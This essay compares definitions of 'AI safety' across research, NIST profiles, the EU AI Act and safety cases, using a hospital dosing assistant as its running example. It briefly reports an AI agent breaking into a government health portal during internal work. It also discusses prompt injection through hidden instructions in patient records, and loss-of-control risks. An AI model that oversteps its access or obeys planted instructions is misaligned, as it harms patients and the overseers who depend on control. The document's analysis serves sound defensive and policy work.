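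In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes the case for engineering with seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users, managers and rules. One lesson is that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In Dobbe's examples, weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Face recognition, however, can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority.

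System safety also offers a way to find the fault. Whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an adequate model of it. Dobbe finds that the Dutch system lacked nearly all of this. It acted on families using information it should not have used, nothing in it represented what a false accusation would do to them, and no safeguard stopped the accusation. On the hospital ward, the dosing assistant cannot observe a patient's current weight if the patient has lost ten kilos since admission and nobody has updated the record. The remedy may be a rule about weighing patients, with no change to the AI model.

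Dobbe's safety engineering covers a broad range of harms, including discrimination and false accusations, which Dobbe treats as hazards. Dobbe and Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore disagree less than it appears. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention Dobbe as one of many authors who connect AI safety with safety engineering, but they argue against the stronger claim that engineering methods define the field. A drafter can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of harms and still require Dobbe's methods wherever there is a system to analyse.

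General-purpose models are harder to fit in. Dobbe holds that a model cannot be safe in isolation, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical services should use simpler models or other solutions. The hospital could follow this advice by buying a program that only calculates doses. Its patients might well be safer, but the general-purpose model would still be on sale to everyone else, including people who want to ask it about pathogens.

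### How the meaning has grown

Fearnley and Habli explain the range of definitions as "concept creep" and don't choose between them. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 for the gradual widening of ideas connected with harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to new kinds of case, such as shunning or the behaviour of adults at work (horizontal creep), and to milder cases, such as a single act or an unintended one (vertical creep).

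Fearnley and Habli start from safety science and describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded horizontally and vertically. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk. Vertically, it has extended from trauma down to everyday harms to wellbeing, such as the anxiety that social media feeds can cause. They think the technology itself drives much of this expansion, because AI systems can adapt to each user and reach huge numbers of people at once. An effect that is mild for most users can be serious for a vulnerable one.

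They see benefits in the wider meaning. Developers who consider more harms are more likely to notice how those harms interact. Safety cases may also become clearer, because people have to say which harms they mean, and for whom, instead of assuming that everyone has physical injury in mind. They also describe drawbacks. People may argue over the field's scope, and the term may become so vague that companies can pass off better performance as better safety.

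How much the meaning of "safety" has widened depends on the starting point. A disaster that killed everyone would harm human health, so existential risk is only partly a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency. But by Krueger's account, the concern about extinction came first, which would make ordinary accidents the later addition. Nelson told Albergotti that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British institute was trying to narrow it. A drafter cannot use any of these histories to decide which definition to adopt now.

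In a single-author paper a year earlier, Habli did define AI safety, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Nobody can be certain of this freedom, so it can only be claimed with a degree of confidence. The causes of harm can range from how developers collected their data to how a busy doctor reads the output. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", so that everyone can contribute to it while specialists keep their proven methods.

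It is a good definition to start from, but two of its words may be too narrow for a legal text. "Use" may not cover a model that does damage before anyone uses it. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal during internal work, and a company could argue that this was testing rather than use. "Development, testing or use" would cover such cases. "Harm" is also narrower than it seems, because Habli treats malicious harm as a security event. A drafter who wants help with weapons to count as a safety matter should say so.

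### What researchers study under the name

One way to test a definition is to compare it with what researchers publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, had no stated safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383, about one in seven.

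They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, the types were:

- noise and outliers in the data
- lack of monitoring
- a badly specified system
- lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that don't match people's preferences
- unsafe exploration
- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change over time
- undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on existential risk

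Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, and that existential risk should not define it. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

The order of the list partly reflects the search terms, which included "robust", so it isn't surprising that noisy data came first. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, and mostly left out company research, preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review therefore shows that a large body of peer-reviewed safety research has little to do with extinction, but it can't establish what share of all safety research that is.

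A later count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used a much narrower definition. It defined safety as work on highly capable systems and risks such as misuse and loss of control, and put general robustness in a separate class. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

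Even under this definition, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others dealt with interpretability, attacks on models, or training. Such research may help against catastrophes without focusing on a particular one.

Silva also found that only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. Part of that gap comes from the definition, which classified most research on social bias as ethics. A more useful finding for a drafter is that several papers report harm to some users, especially speakers of African American English, from toxic-language filters and other measures meant to make models safer. The researchers presented and published this work as ethics. If a law counts only catastrophes as safety matters, a developer could add a filter that blocks questions about weapons, find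 that it also blocks people who write in a particular dialect, and truthfully report that safety had improved.

### Objections to a term that covers everything

John Tasioulas, who directed the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained early on that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched "safety" beyond catastrophes and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (University of Oxford, 2023). Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic* (2024) quotes him calling the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns" whose value might be largely symbolic.

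The complaint is as much about the lack of structure as about the length. A regulator with money for ten inspectors can't tell from such a list whether to send them to hospitals, banks or AI developers. A government could answer the complaint without cutting any items by ranking them and naming a body responsible for each, though few declarations do this.

Albergotti compares the broad view with the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm. Few people would also ask it to stop discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Staff who know how to fit guards on a machine may know nothing about these problems. The comparison is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but a weaker one against a broad definition, because several agencies can share the same definition.

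Albergotti also predicted that putting bioweapons and the diversity of AI-generated pictures under one heading would expose both to the same political attacks, and that safety might come to mean "woke AI". Later events partly fit this prediction, since the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names and the British one also dropped bias as a topic. But both governments had other motives, including economic competition, so it is hard to say how much the broad meaning of safety contributed. Nelson answered in 2024 that much of the broad agenda, including teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had some support from both American parties.

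A broad definition can also be bad for the subjects it includes. An article in The Conversation says that before the summit, some people worried that making "safety" the main theme would make AI regulation look like a technical job for experts in industry and government. The article describes this worry as somewhat misplaced in light of the declaration. The worry still applies to a subject like unemployment, where much of the argument is about who should gain and who should pay. Engineers can estimate how many jobs a system will replace, but they have no special authority on how to share the proceeds.

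### What each definition changes in practice

| Definition | Who is responsible | Evidence that counts | What gets funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Suppliers and operators, under the regulator for their sector | Error counts, accident records and tests where people use the system | Ways to prevent injury and damage from particular products |
| Catastrophic | Developers of the most capable models, and the public bodies that test them | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards, and near misses | Work on weapons, hacking and loss of control |
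| Broad | Several bodies, each for its own kind of harm | All of these, plus audits and studies of the people affected | Whatever reduces harm, if funders can compare very different projects |

The last column is the least certain. Fearnley and Habli argue that a field's boundaries affect where money and influence go, as do Harding and Kirk-Giannini, but neither paper has figures on funding.

The definition of safety also affects what evidence an inspector collects. Suppose the hospital's assistant proposes dangerously little pain relief for 4% of patients from one ethnic group and 0.5% of everyone else, and that one patient in 20 belongs to the group. The overall rate is 0.675%, which is close to the rate for most patients. An inspector with a narrow definition would count every one of these errors, since untreated pain harms health, but might never break them down by group. An inspector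 with a broad definition would have to compare the groups, and would find an eightfold difference. A body that tests only for catastrophes would have no reason to examine pain relief.

The definition of safety can also change who is responsible for preventing harm. Dobbe objects that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists malfunctions as a source of "unintended" harm and refers to what users intend. A user such as a nurse can't be expected to spot a flaw inside a model. Once developers know that a type of failure happens, they can foresee it, and Dobbe wants them and the organisations that deploy the system to be responsible for preventing it. A drafter using any of the three definitions can assign responsibility this way by replacing "unintended" with "foreseeable".

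Different documents can reasonably define AI safety more or less broadly. A law with penalties should list the harms it covers, because companies need to know in advance what would break it. A technical standard works best when it covers measurable harms, which usually means a narrow definition. A research programme can be broad, because a wrong guess about relevance wastes a grant rather than leading to a prosecution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) avoids much of the argument by grouping research by type of work: assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. Its readers can agree that better monitoring is needed without first agreeing on which harms count as safety issues.

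Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and want the two kinds of research to appear at the same conferences. Shared conferences would take little effort and would help a researcher who studies toxic language learn about new ways of looking inside models. Merging the teams is riskier, because a company under pressure could drop one of the subjects without closing a department. If a drafter leaves a subject out of "safety", the same document should name who else is responsible for it.

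## How to connect the two meanings in one framework

A company that sells a dosing assistant may need both meanings of "safe" in one contract, because a hospital will ask about wrong doses and a government buyer may also ask about weapons. There are four main ways to connect the two meanings: add frontier risks to a trustworthy AI list, write separate legal rules for each meaning, cover both with one term, or use one form of argument for both.

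### Adding frontier risks to a trustworthy AI list

In July 2024 NIST extended its framework to generative AI with *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. The profile keeps the seven characteristics and adds 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They include harmful bias, loss of privacy, confabulation (confident but false output), and easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST labels each risk with the characteristics it affects, then gives about 35 pages of suggested actions.

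NIST's generative AI profile lists help with weapons as a risk under the characteristics "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable". It doesn't list that risk under "Secure and Resilient", although NIST's 2023 framework deals with misuse mainly under that heading. A supplier that follows the profile therefore can't leave malicious users to its security team alone.

Other labels are less helpful. At least nine of the 12 risks are labelled "Safe", so the label doesn't distinguish a wrong dose from a nerve agent. Harmful bias is labelled "Fair" and "Valid and Reliable" but not "Safe", even though giving one ethnic group too little pain relief would harm those patients' health.

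The main advantage of extending a list is that an organisation can keep its existing process. The hospital's pharmacist could add the new risks to the hazard list and follow the same steps as before. Harm can also be measured in the same way for both kinds of danger. The profile notes that harm is judged against a baseline, and it often compares a person's situation with what it would have been without any AI. Testers make the same comparison when they measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

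The profile's main drawback is that it covers only risks for which there was evidence in 2024. It leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems and has no entry for loss of control. It also cites research that found language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies tested much weaker models than Claude Mythos 5.2, so they are not evidence about models sold in late 2026.

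While NIST was drafting the weapons entry, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked it to rename "CBRN Information" as "CBRN Capabilities", to separate the four kinds of weapon, or to do both. The final entry is called "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and still covers all four. The wording matters because a model that designs a new toxin does more than repeat existing information. Separate entries would also have made sense, since biological agents, unlike chemical ones, can spread from person to person.

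Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the NIST framework towards frontier safety. Version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025) is mainly for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It recommends that they set limits on unacceptable risk, track important risks that nobody can measure yet, and check both before deciding whether to go ahead. They should also assess whether a model could have catastrophic effects, including through related failures in many high-stakes uses at once, for example if a faulty update reached 100 hospitals.

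In February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents. According to PPC Land (2026), the profile argues that approaches centred on the model cannot deal adequately with systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals. The profile fills part of the gap NIST left, but it adds another document. A supplier could truthfully claim to follow the NIST framework without reading any of the three profiles, so a buyer should ask which ones it used.

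### Separate legal tracks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates the two meanings. Its rules for AI systems resemble product safety law. They classify systems by intended purpose and treat some as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A dosing assistant would normally count as high-risk, because EU law generally treats software that recommends drug doses as a medical device that needs an outside assessor's approval.

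Other rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and can spread at scale through products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' wide reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

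Systemic risk in the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophe. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage of the Act, lists examples including major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties for these models. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", though it also expects developers to consider the software that a model may become part of. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks:

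- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reducing the risks until all are acceptable. Manipulation is unusual because it appears in neither California's definition of catastrophic risk nor the three dangers in Anthropic's August 2026 assessment.

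The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Powers of the EU's AI Office to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
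| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the AI Office can already enforce the rules on frontier models, but the high-risk rules for a dosing assistant are still 20 months away. Until then, existing medical device law applies to the assistant. A supplier that already claims to meet the Act's high-risk requirements has prepared early, but no authority will have checked that claim under those rules.

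The details could also change before 2028. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product laws already protect people as well as parts of the AI Act do, so that those parts need not apply. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change how the Act lists medical device law. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that replaces the model inside its assistant might lose that exemption.

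The 2026 regulation also redefined "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems are high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only assist users or add convenience don't have a safety purpose. But a supplier could not take a dosing assistant outside the definition just by describing it that way, because a wrong dose would endanger a patient.

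Separate tracks have the advantage of making someone responsible for each danger. The supplier and the hospital have duties for the assistant, and the developer has duties for the model. Neither side can count the other's compliance as its own. Both tracks cover fundamental rights, so bias is still addressed. The 2026 regulation allows suppliers to process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The supplier could use that permission to check whether the assistant proposes too little pain relief for one group.

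The disadvantage is that neither track clearly covers some harms. One example is a faulty update that causes wrong doses in 100 hospitals, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover it, because its examples include major accidents and serious consequences for public health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a wrong dose comes from something the model does badly. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the definition applies, and in the meantime each hospital would see only its own patients' injuries.

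The gap is narrower when one company makes both the model and the product, because the AI Office then supervises both, with exceptions for some sectors. If an independent supplier built the assistant, national authorities would supervise it while the AI Office supervised the model.

### One term for everything

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers a range of emerging risks from general-purpose AI, but not every harm that AI can cause. Inside Privacy describes its three categories as malicious use, in which someone intends harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended limits; and systemic risks, which are wider social harms from widespread use. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, malicious use includes weapons and cyberattacks, malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and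 human autonomy.

The hospital's wrong dose therefore belongs in the same category as a model that escapes human control. This makes some sense because in both cases a system does something its designers didn't want. Amodei and colleagues used "accident" in much the same way. But a pharmacist can count wrong doses, while loss of control has to be judged largely from tests and near misses, so people can't tell from the shared category what evidence to collect.

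"Systemic risk" also means something different in the report than in EU law. In the report, a terrorist using a model to make a weapon is an example of malicious use, and "systemic" refers to effects such as lost jobs. In the EU's Code of Practice, help with the same weapon is a systemic risk. If a developer says it has "assessed systemic risks", readers need to know whether it looked at help with weapons or at effects such as lost jobs.

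The categories overlap too. NIST tried a similar grouping in a footnote to its profile and put data privacy in all three categories. That is reasonable, since a model can leak a patient's record by mistake, a thief can use the model to steal the record, and routine leaks can change how much people tell their doctors.

These problems matter less in a scientific survey than they would in a law. The *International AI safety report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page on it, so nobody has to enforce its categories. The umbrella term lets governments with different worries read the same evidence, which is its main purpose in the report.

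Japan uses "AI safety" as an umbrella term for a more practical purpose. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2026) is for people who develop or provide AI systems built on language models. In the English wording of a paper by the institute, AI safety is a state, "based on the human-centric concept", in which safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency are maintained. The aim is to reduce societal risks, which can be physical, psychological or economic.

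"Safety" is therefore one of six elements of "AI safety". The definition is less circular in Japanese, because the guide uses the English loanword *sēfuti* for the umbrella term and the ordinary word *anzensei* for the element. *Anzensei* here means avoiding harm to people's lives, bodies, property and minds, and to the environment, which is close to the NIST definition. An English translation that uses "safety" for both words loses the distinction.

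The July 2026 edition also covers AI agents. The institute drew more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents and added an evaluation area called "observation and control". Evaluators might ask whether people can observe and control an agent that deletes files or raises its own access rights, or whether the agent sends harmful requests to outside systems. An evaluator asking these questions about OpenAI's agent would have been looking for behaviour like the Medicare breach.

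The guide links an agent's autonomous behaviour to human-centredness, security and transparency, but not to the narrower element of safety, *anzensei*. It does link output about terrorism to *anzensei*. Loss of control therefore counts as an AI safety problem in Japan, but not directly as an *anzensei* problem, and someone who searched the guide only for *anzensei* could miss it.

A broad term is suitable for the title of a guide or an institute, but not for reporting the result of an evaluation. The guide has 11 areas, counting observation and control as one. If an agent passed ten of them, a supplier could report that it had passed 91% of an "AI safety" evaluation, even if the failure was that nobody could stop the agent. Buyers should therefore ask for a separate result for each area.

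### One form of argument

A safety case can connect the two meanings while keeping them distinct. Anyone writing one must state a claim, show what supports it and disclose their assumptions, whether the claim is about doses or pathogens.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for both narrow AI and systems built on frontier models. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects technical evidence with social and ethical questions, and a grounded one keeps long-established safety practices, such as attention to context and effort in proportion to the risk. The paper gives particular attention to new hazardous behaviour that emerges from the capabilities of frontier models.

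For the hospital, the main claim might be that nurses can use the assistant on adult wards at a tolerable risk to patients and to people outside the hospital. That would depend on at least four smaller claims:

1. Accidental dosing errors will cause no more than 0.1 serious harms a year.
2. Hidden instructions in a patient's record can't get a dangerous dose past both the assistant and the pump.
3. The assistant doesn't give anyone useful help with a weapon.
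4. The assistant can't act beyond the permissions the hospital has given it, and staff can switch it off.

If the main claim needs all four, it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ is true. Then

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all the claims are true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

If the hospital had 95% confidence in each of the four claims, its confidence in all four together could be between 80% and 95%. If its confidence in the fourth claim fell to 60%, the range would be 45% to 60%, and better figures on wrong doses could not raise it above 60%. This makes it harder to use strong evidence about one danger to hide weak evidence about another. The percentages would mostly be judgements, so their main use is to show which claim needs more work.

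The lack of a single defined use matters less here because the hospital's case is about the assistant, not the model. The hospital still needs the developer's evidence about the model, and has to check that the developer's assumptions fit its own use. Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 mainly concerns use inside the company, so it would support the hospital's fourth claim only indirectly.

A case for deployment may also come too late, because an agent can do damage during a developer's internal work, as in the Medicare breach. The developer would need to make a case for internal use first.

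Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades. They missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. A hospital could make the same mistake if it began with ten good years of doses and then looked for reasons to call the assistant safe. It should pay somebody outside the project to look for flaws in the argument.

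Even so, a safety case is the best of the four ways to connect the two meanings of "safety", because it ties each claim to its own evidence. It costs more than the others and is harder to compare between products. The hospital can make the safety case easier to check by using NIST's labels for the risks and following the EU's division of duties between the companies that make the model and the product.

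### The hospital's assistant in both vocabularies

The table translates four dangers from one vocabulary into the other. The NIST labels in the first three rows are the most relevant ones from the Generative AI Profile. The profile has no entry for loss of control, so the last row uses the 2023 framework, whose "Safe" section recommends having a way to intervene or shut a system down.

| Danger | NIST characteristic | Frontier category | Who is responsible | Evidence needed |
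|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes a wrong dose | Safe; Valid and Reliable | None for a single error. A malfunction in the International AI Safety Report | Supplier and hospital | Error rate on the hospital's own cases, catch rate on the wards, and expected serious harms compared with the limit |
| Hidden text in a record makes the assistant propose an overdose | Safe; Secure and Resilient | Usually none, unless it is part of a much larger cyberattack | Supplier for the assistant, hospital for its records and pumps, developer for the model's resistance | Attacks by testers who can change their methods, and a check that the pump doesn't rely on the same record |
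| Someone gets help with a weapon | Safe; Explainable and Interpretable | Misuse: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Developer for the model, supplier for what the assistant will answer | Tests of the model without its safeguards, then attacks on the safeguards |
| The system acts outside human control | Safe (nearest match) | Loss of control | Developer for the model, supplier and hospital for the tools and permissions they give it | Tests for misconduct, records of near misses, limits on access, and a shutdown that staff have practised |

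Frontier categories fit the first two rows poorly, so the hospital can't expect a frontier developer's report to cover those dangers, which may still be large.

If testers hide 300 misleading instructions of one kind and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such instructions would work, provided their examples are typical. But even a 1% success rate would be too high against an attacker who can send hundreds of letters. The testers would also have learned little about other kinds of instruction, so they should keep changing their methods and report which ones they tried.

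In the weapons row, the answer for the model can differ from the answer for the assistant. The supplier could restrict the assistant to doses from an approved table, with no free text in its answers. A visitor who found an unlocked terminal could then get nothing useful about pathogens from it. The model would be no less capable, and the same visitor could try to reach it through another product. The supplier could claim that its assistant gives no help with weapons, but it would need the developer's evidence to make any claim about the model.

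Permissions make a similar difference in the last row. An assistant that can only display a dose has few ways to do damage on its own. If the supplier later lets it order drugs, change records or set the pump, it becomes more like an agent, and the hospital needs to review the row again even if the model and its error rate haven't changed.

### A model safety statement

A useful safety statement specifies the object, the use, the harms, the threshold, the evidence and the exclusions, so readers don't have to guess which meaning of "safe" applies. It should include who set the threshold and when, so readers can tell whether it was set before the results. It should also refer readers to where the excluded harms are covered, because someone still needs to be responsible for them.

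The example below covers the hospital's assistant and the model inside it. All the details are invented, including the developer's results. The supplier and the developer would each sign their own column, since neither has the evidence to vouch for the other's claims.

| Part | Statement for the dosing assistant | Statement for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Dosing assistant version 4.2, with the named model version and the pump limit switched on | The named model version, with the safeguards that customers receive |
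| Use | Trained nurses on adult general wards, up to 10,000 queries a month, with a second check of every dose | Any use by customers. The developer's internal use has a separate statement |
| Harms | Serious injury or death from a wrong dose, whether accidental or caused by hidden instructions | Meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons |
| Threshold | At most 0.1 expected serious harms a year from accidental errors, and no dangerous dose past both the assistant and the pump in attack tests. The hospital and patients' representatives set both limits before testing | No meaningful help to a person with basic technical training while the safeguards are on. The developer set this limit, and the statement gives its date and any later changes |
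| Evidence | An estimate of 0.06 serious harms a year, from past cases and ward audits. It assumes that one uncaught error in ten causes serious harm; at one in five, the estimate would be 0.12 and the assistant would fail. None of 300 planted instructions succeeded | Without safeguards, the model exceeded the limit. With them, outside testers found no reliable way to get that help in six weeks. The full report gives their methods and level of access |
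| Exclusions | Children's wards and any use without the second check. A separate report compares results between ethnic groups. For weapons and loss of control, see the developer's statements. This one lapses after a year, or sooner if the model, the pump or the assistant's permissions change | Accuracy of drug doses, fairness, new kinds of weapon, and copies of the model without safeguards. This statement lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards |
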